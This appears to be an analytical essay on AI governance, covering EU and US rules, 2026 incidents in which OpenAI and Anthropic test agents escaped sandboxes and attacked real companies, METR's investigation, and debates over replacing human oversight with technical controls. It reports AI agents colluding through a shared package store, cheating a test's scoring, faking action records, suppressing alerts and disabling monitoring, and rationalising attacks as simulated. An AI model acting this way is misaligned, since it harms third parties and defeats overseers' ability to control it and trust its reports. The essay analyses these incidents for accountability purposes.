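Legislators have begun to make parts of this internal structure compulsory. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

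Article 14 also requires the system's supplier to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness will not help much, and the article does not expressly require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article goes further and normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

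These duties are not yet in force. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

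California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure the framework is followed. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also follow it, so a company whose framework gives a control owner a veto may be breaking the law if it ignores that veto.

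A legal obligation to follow a safety framework is only as strong as the commitments in that framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. To examine what the frameworks commit companies to do, they assess twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management, with governance as one of four areas. SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the framework rules cover.

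SB 53 also gives employees a protected way to report dangers, which the accord lacks. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

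Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow, and includes losing control of a model when this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a misconfigured test, as several did in 2026, may not meet the definition if nobody is hurt.

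New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). To meet that deadline, a company needs someone to read the alert, recognise it as reportable and have the authority to tell the state, possibly over a weekend. Neither state requires an outside check of the controls before a release, though Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028.

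## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 showed about controls and management

In June 2026, OpenAI staff read an alert promptly, traced it to the right cause and still let the agents carry on. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests.

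OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards that their products normally have, to measure what the models could do without them. Everyone else's safety therefore depended on keeping the tests isolated from the internet.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents described in OpenAI's technical report on the incident were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack software through a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox without direct internet access. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages and began using it to leave messages for one another. They reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

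According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could cheat on tasks they could not solve.

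OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date | What staff learned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
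| 5 July | The store had crashed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July it connected them to the Hugging Face attack |

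OpenAI had evidence from May onwards that isolation, the control that should have held, was failing. By 27 June the responders also knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI writes that when it rebuilt the store in early July, more than a week later, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response.

Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had a good opportunity to check that the isolation now worked by having the same models attack the rebuilt store. It lists the repairs it made but mentions no such test. The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July.

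A more routine step, removing unsolved tasks from the test, might also have helped. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Without them, far fewer agents would have had a reason to look for a way to cheat.

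Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The alert on 19 July came from a later episode, in which agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems rather than Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI's part, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

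OpenAI has answered for the incident as a company. OpenAI (2026) announced a review under the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board, and later published the technical report. But in the report, OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart or who owned the sandbox. It promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing tests and restoring systems, which suggests they had been unclear. A company has good reasons not to name an on-call engineer, but they do not apply to the executive responsible for the control.

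### What METR could establish

In July 2026 METR proposed a process for independently investigating such incidents. The Decoder reported that investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived anyone or colluded. Investigators would then look for causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

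OpenAI agreed to the narrower kind of investigation. The agreement of 29 July covered seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the other one, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

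METR's report also left out the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but it covers little of how OpenAI managed them. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for information about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

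Within these limits, the access was unusually good. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received the contents of the main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning.

They got much of this because OpenAI invited them back. The original plan allowed two days. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so it could have missed agents that behaved differently. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and METR substantially revised its report.

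METR could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of them the agents under investigation had faked the record of some of their actions, apparently as small trials of a method for deceiving the test's scorer.

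OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says the report notes every removal important to its conclusions. One of the noted removals concerned how the main model was trained and used.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR writes that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less need to worry about future invitations.

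### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents within a day and another in August.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
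|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It attacked after being unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, and reached a database of production data | Its reasoning identified the company as real, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
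| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

An outside partner had built all four tests. In its July report, Anthropic identified the partner as Irregular, which designs security evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open.

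Anyone could have discovered the internet access by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The earliest incident, in January, went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July had not noticed either. One outside control, the public software repository's security system, did work and removed the malicious package after about an hour.

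The discovery of the January incident shows that preparing for an outside review can reveal problems an internal search missed. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, staff collecting material for METR found a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, largely because Claude's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence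 in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The July example Anthropic had pointed to, in which its newest model stopped by itself, also became less encouraging, because the model kept attacking in most reruns. A company's first account of an incident can be candid and still wrong, which is a reason to let outsiders see the underlying records.

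Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a policy of reviewing failures without assigning blame. Such a policy helps engineers speak openly, but it leaves unclear who at either company should have checked the connection.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

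The other two companies' cases are broadly similar. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models, and is adding several independent layers of isolation to its research systems. It is also extending the software that monitors models' reasoning to all work in which a model can use tools. In its most important change to management, OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the staff knew that the alert was real, so this rule would have required them to pause.

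Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A large security programme that began in April had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners.

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and introduced a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable.

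Neither set of changes removes the need for judgement. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. Automated monitors can also be wrong. A new monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and a person relying on that monitor would have made the same mistake.

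Hugging Face made changes as well, although it was the victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI then allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

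California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $200,000, though the court might count them differently. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. These demands could matter more than the penalties. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

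OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its stronger safeguards and its contact with the attorney general's office. The independent report gives OpenAI limited support, because METR did not examine whether the safeguards were adequate or whether OpenAI ignored the warnings in May. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

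The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

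### Weak controls or unchecked ones

If the controls were simply too weak, the main remedy is better engineering. The OpenAI incident partly supports this reading. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and when staff closed one route, the agents soon found another. An inspector who compared the sandbox's settings with the company's policy would probably have approved the sandbox.

Anthropic's incidents support the opposite conclusion. Closing the connection would have prevented all four, and a simple test would have shown that it was open. Anthropic had already been using its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. When it later scanned recent tests run in them, it found some misconfigurations but no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. The harm occurred in a partner's environment, where Anthropic had done less checking. The comparison suggests that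 the extra checking helped, although the tests differed and Anthropic conducted the scan itself.

OpenAI's main problem was that nothing obliged it to act on the information it had. Its monitoring had revealed that the isolation was failing, but the tests continued or soon resumed. The second reading therefore fits both companies better if it includes the fact that nobody had to show that the isolation worked before the tests could run. Stronger sandboxes would have made the break-ins harder, but without a duty to show that they work, a company may not learn that they have failed, or may learn it and keep testing.

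No outside body required such proof either. The attorney general and the FTC began asking questions only after the break-ins, and the state says OpenAI did not answer them properly.

The evidence does not show whether the safeguards in the companies' products would have prevented the attacks. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both companies ran these tests afterwards, when they knew what to look for. Outsiders also cannot tell how serious the 80 or more alleged losses of control were, because the state says it has not received the details.

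OpenAI has also not explained why its staff let the run continue on 27 June. If they lacked the authority to stop it, clearer rules about who can stop a run should help. If they had the authority but did not want to lose the results, the company also needs to reduce what the people running a test lose by stopping it.

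## Whether technical controls can replace human governance

Since OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, an engineer might conclude that the people were the weak part and that the platform should have stopped the agents by itself. An engineer who took this reasoning further might propose that the platform handle all governance of agents, without depending on people.

### The argument for replacement

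The argument rests on three premises:

1. Agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review.
2. A check that runs on every action is more dependable than a rule that people must remember to apply.
3. What matters about an agent's behaviour is that it stays within acceptable bounds.

If all three hold, a company should write the bounds into its platform and let the platform apply them. People would still choose the bounds, much as a legislature passes laws, but nobody would have to supervise the agents afterwards.

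The first premise is hard to dispute at a company that merges a code change every three seconds. Knight Capital's losses illustrate the second, because an installation program that could not finish until all the servers matched would have caught the technician's mistake. As for the third, a customer who receives the right refund has little reason to care whether a supervisor or a program ensured it. Technical controls also don't depend on someone being awake at night or having the courage to stop a profitable release.

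In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) gave this view its best-known support by arguing that software regulates people as law does. Lessig lists four regulators of behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes the design of software. A speed bump, as architecture, slows even drivers who have never read the speed limit. Likewise, a $1,000 cap in the gateway limits the refund agent before any money leaves, without a court or a police officer.

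But Lessig meant the comparison as a warning. In his 2000 essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he complains that people who equate liberty with freedom from government overlook the regulator built into cyberspace. For example, according to Tech Insider's 1999 article *The Code Is the Law*, hardly anyone objected in 1995 when Netscape's browser introduced cookies, which made it easier to track users.

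If a refund cap regulates customers as a law would, they can reasonably ask who made it, where they can read it and how to get it changed, and somebody has to answer them. Lessig's point therefore supports the claim that code has power over people, but it doesn't show that code can govern without human involvement.

### Speed and misplaced blame

The first premise is true of individual actions, but much of governance has never depended on reviewing each one. A tax authority audits a small share of returns, and a court usually hears a case long after the events. The retailer's staff can set limits in advance, examine a sample of refunds and investigate complaints, however fast the agent works. A company can also choose to slow the agent down by holding the few actions that matter most until someone has looked at them.

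The premise does count against appointing a reviewer who cannot keep up. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator in that position can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the pilots had little practice flying by hand in such conditions because the automation normally did it for them. A supervisor with 84 seconds for each refund claim is in a similar position, with less at stake.

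A defender of replacement can also use this example to argue that having no supervisor is better than having a scapegoat. Removing the supervisor spares them unfair blame, but it does not settle who should be held responsible instead. Andreas Matthias (2004) argues in *The Responsibility Gap* that it may be nobody. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully predict its behaviour, so it would be unjust to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

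Matthias's argument works better for blame than for accountability. The retailer cannot predict which claims its agent will misjudge, but it can measure how often this happens, and whoever accepted that error rate made a decision with foreseeable results. Similarly, someone who chose to keep a dog may deserve no blame for its first bite, but many US states make the owner pay for it even if the dog had never shown aggression.

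### Rules without discretion

Most critics of the second premise come from law. Karen Yeung (2008), in *Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design*, points out that inspectors can decline to enforce a rule where it makes no sense, whereas a rule built into a design is enforced automatically. Any mistake in the rule is then enforced too. If a freezer breaks down and ruins its contents, and the fair refund is $1,040, the retailer's gateway blocks the refund even if every employee who has seen the claim thinks it should be paid.

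In *Code-driven Law*, Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) is more concerned with whether people can argue about what a rule means. Laws use words such as "reasonable", whose meaning people can dispute in cases the legislators didn't foresee. A programmer has to fix the meaning in advance for every future case. The retailer's rule uses an amount that nobody can dispute and leaves out the disputable question of whether the goods were faulty.

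Roger Brownsword's *Code, Control, and Choice* (2005) raises a moral objection: technology that makes wrongdoing impossible also takes away people's opportunity to do the right thing for the right reason. This objection has little force for an AI refund agent, unless removing the agent's options could wrong it. It applies better to the staff, because a supervisor whose screen shows no approval button for refunds above $1,000 may stop asking whether the customer deserves the money.

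Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates this on a large scale. It calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied, and then left it to them to prove the figure wrong. But the scheme is also a case against relying on people. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that officials went ahead despite receiving legal advice in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law.

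Human discretion can also be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum applicant in the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another. Judges at least have to give a decision that someone can appeal, but a shop supervisor who quietly waives the rules for a friend may leave no trace. A policy engine applies the same version of the rule to everyone and logs the result.

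So discretion is worth keeping only if others can check how it is used. The "ask a person" answer meets this condition if the supervisor must give a reason and someone compares decisions across supervisors. The second premise holds for rules about things the platform can measure, such as amounts, dates and destinations. It is much weaker for rules that depend on whether a customer was honest or a delay was reasonable, because the platform then applies a substitute for the rule, even if it does so dependably.

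### Harm within the bounds

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is also its weakest. An action can satisfy every rule and still hurt someone. When that happens, the log shows a correct "allow", no alarm goes off, and the injured person wants an explanation that none of the controls can provide.

Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, gave four reasons why such explanations are often missing: many people contribute to a system, so each can point to the others; companies treat bugs as inevitable; people blame the computer; and software makers claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. All four apply to agents. Saying "the policy engine allowed it" blames the computer, and more parties are involved than in 1996, including a developer, an agent supplier and a deployer.

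A defender could reply that injured people mostly want compensation, which doesn't require an explanation. Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people injured in accidents regardless of fault, and in exchange largely prevents them from suing for damages. The retailer could similarly pay anyone who complains about a small loss, which would often cost less than an inquiry.

Compensation works well for small, repairable losses. But it reaches only people who notice the harm and report it, and it can't make a leaked medical record private again. Someone must also decide who pays and how much, and without an investigation the company may go on causing the same harm. It is enough for a system to stay within its bounds when the stakes are low and its actions are easy to undo. In other cases, people also have to find out whether the bounds were right.

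### Which tasks controls can take over

"Governance" covers several tasks, and the case for replacement is much better for some than for others.

| Task | Can a technical control replace people? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Yes, for rules about things the platform can measure | It checks every action, but cannot apply a rule that depends on facts it lacks |
| Detect | It can assist | It finds known warning signs in huge numbers of actions; people recognise harms that nobody has described yet |
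| Record | Yes, once people have decided what to record | It notes each action as it happens, without forgetting or tidying up |
| Explain | It can assist | The log shows which rule allowed an action; only people can say why they chose the rule |
| Judge | Only questions of measurable fact; otherwise it can assist | It can compare an action with a rule, but has no authority to settle whether the rule was fair |
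| Sanction | Neither replace nor assist, except to collect an agreed penalty | An agent has nothing to lose, and punishing a person or company takes legal or managerial authority |
| Repair | Yes, if the action is reversible; otherwise it can assist | It can restore a file, but cannot retrieve leaked data or negotiate compensation |
| Revise the rule | It can assist | It can test a new rule on past cases; choosing who bears the remaining errors is a decision someone must defend |

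Software can replace people in judging whether a tennis ball is out, but people still have to deal with its failures. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras and software. Whether a ball landed out is a matter of measurement, and the software can call it consistently. During one match on Centre Court, however, the operators switched part of the system off by mistake, and it missed three calls in a single game. The umpire had to decide what to do about a point in progress. The organisers had to explain the failure and apologise, and they then removed the operators' ability to switch the tracking off manually.

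Refund disputes are less clear-cut than line calls, but models may well come to judge them more accurately than a hurried supervisor does. The retailer would then have good reason to let a model decide most of them. But the model's accuracy would not determine who hears appeals, or who is accountable if the model turns out to have treated one group of customers unfairly for a year.

The entry on sanctions would still hold if a platform's software deducted a penalty from a supplier's deposit whenever the supplier's agent exceeded a limit. The software would only collect the money. The supplier would owe it because people signed a contract, and a court would hear any dispute.

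### A refund the rule allowed

Suppose a coffee grinder that cost $180 breaks in the fourth year of a five-year warranty, and the customer asks for a repair. The agent refunds the $180 instead, which closes the order and ends the warranty. The same model now costs $260, so the customer is $80 short.

Every control worked as designed. The agent had permission to pay refunds, the amount was below $200, the money went to the right card, and the log is complete. The rule could not catch the mistake because nobody had considered that a customer might not want a refund.

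The retailer, as a company, is accountable to the customer. A tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar question in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that they could apply for a discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

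Inside the retailer, the control owner should explain why the rule checked only the amount, and whoever let the agent choose between repairs and refunds should explain that decision. Either might have a good defence, perhaps that such mistakes are rare and a customer can reach a person who will correct them. The supervisor never saw the request, so they have nothing to answer for. The model's developer would have something to explain if it had assured the retailer that the model reliably followed warranty terms.

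The retailer can then reverse the refund, repair the grinder and require the platform to record which remedy the customer asked for, so that a control can catch this mistake in future. If no people had been involved, the complaint would have gone back to the agent, which could have correctly confirmed that the refund was within policy.

### When several firms' agents share the work

The retailer's agent might send the photograph of the grinder to one company's service, which reads the serial number, and the customer's history to another, which estimates the risk of fraud. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of where accountability ends up in such arrangements.

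They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software decides who does each part, from the accountability boundary, where the responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off are. An agent that distributes work among other firms' services, which they call an orchestrator, can easily move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary.

Whether accountability can move with the work depends on how hard it is to establish that a result is correct and that the company could defend it, and on whether responsibility can be transferred, for example through a contract or insurance. The retailer can easily check a serial number against its own records and can make the supplier pay for errors, so it can buy that service like any other component. A fraud accusation is hard to check, and the retailer cannot send a wrongly accused customer to a supplier to resolve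 it. In that case Hydari and Muzaffar would expect the retailer to keep the evidence and make the final decision itself, even if another firm's software does some of the analysis.

Low verification costs are not enough by themselves. A lawyer who checks every citation in a court brief is still responsible for the brief, because the duty belongs to the lawyer. Many services combine work that carries such a duty with work that does not, and the theory predicts that firms will separate the two. A legal software company might let any agent use its citation checker but keep control of the process that leads to a signed opinion.

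A company can be left responsible for a system's behaviour but unable to account for it. If the orchestrator's owner holds the evidence and the approval records, for example, the retailer still has to answer to the customer but may be unable to show what happened. Agents make it harder to show this because the same request can follow a different path each time. The records therefore have to include the services the orchestrator called and the decisions it made, as well as the final result.

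Hydari and Muzaffar also coin the term "rule debt" for decision rules that drift out of a company's governed systems and into informal instructions to agents. For example, a support manager might tell an agent in its prompt to be generous to customers who mention a holiday. Nobody owns this rule, tests it or keeps its earlier versions, and it may contradict the official policy. After a few hundred such additions, the company no longer knows what its policy is. Technical controls do better here than loosely supervised people, because a policy engine's rules have a version history and can have named owners.

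The theory offers worked examples from fields such as law and auditing, but no measurements of what firms do. It also allows that responsibility for agents' work could become easier to transfer. Automated investment advisers became workable in the United States partly because they operated under the existing rules for registered advisers, and the regulator's staff clarified what those rules required. Certification and insurance could have a similar effect for agents.

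### When the provider holds the controls

The retailer has to answer for the services it buys. A customer may also worry that a supplier will control what the customer can do. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, have fought over this in two courts.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

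According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version of Claude, than over its ordinary product.

| Means of influence | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains each version | Anthropic trains each version; the Pentagon and cloud companies test it before use |
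| Safeguards during use | They detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | They record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Users agree to it | The Pentagon's suppliers agree to a looser one; Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon uses the model |

Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down, so the two prohibitions were promises in a contract, with no technical control to enforce them.

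The Pentagon nevertheless had reasons for concern. A commander who relies on a model needs it to work during an operation, and an official memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable it or alter its behaviour. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government feared the company's views on AI safety might lead it to shut the model off. The department also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. A provider's restrictions can also interfere with work when the provider means no harm. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

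Another argument is democratic, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank sympathetic to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues more narrowly that the military cannot be sure what it has bought if a company reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

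Anthropic replied that its restrictions reflected what it knew about the model. It did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had stated the restrictions openly, and the Pentagon had given it a top-secret clearance while they were in force. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it.

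The courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. A day after the designation, a senior official had told Anthropic in writing that "we are very close here" on a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

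On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, under a different law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. Although Anthropic has no off switch, the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The department will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

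The majority held that the definition depends on what a company does and not why, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this treats an open contract term like an act of sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on similar grounds and warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

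The ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

The majority was right that a provider can influence a customer through training, even if the customer runs the model on its own computers. Testing each version reduces the customer's dependence on the provider but can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. However, every company that trains models has this influence, so it cannot be the reason Anthropic alone was a risk, whereas refusing a contract term did set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

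Neither side's preferred terms would have made the Pentagon's use of Claude structurally accountable. Under "any lawful use", the department would be the first to judge what the law allows, often in secret. Under Anthropic's terms, a private company would set two of the limits, and it had no way to find out whether the department observed them. If Congress wrote the limits, that would meet the democratic objection to a company setting them, and an inspector cleared to examine how the department uses the model could detect breaches.

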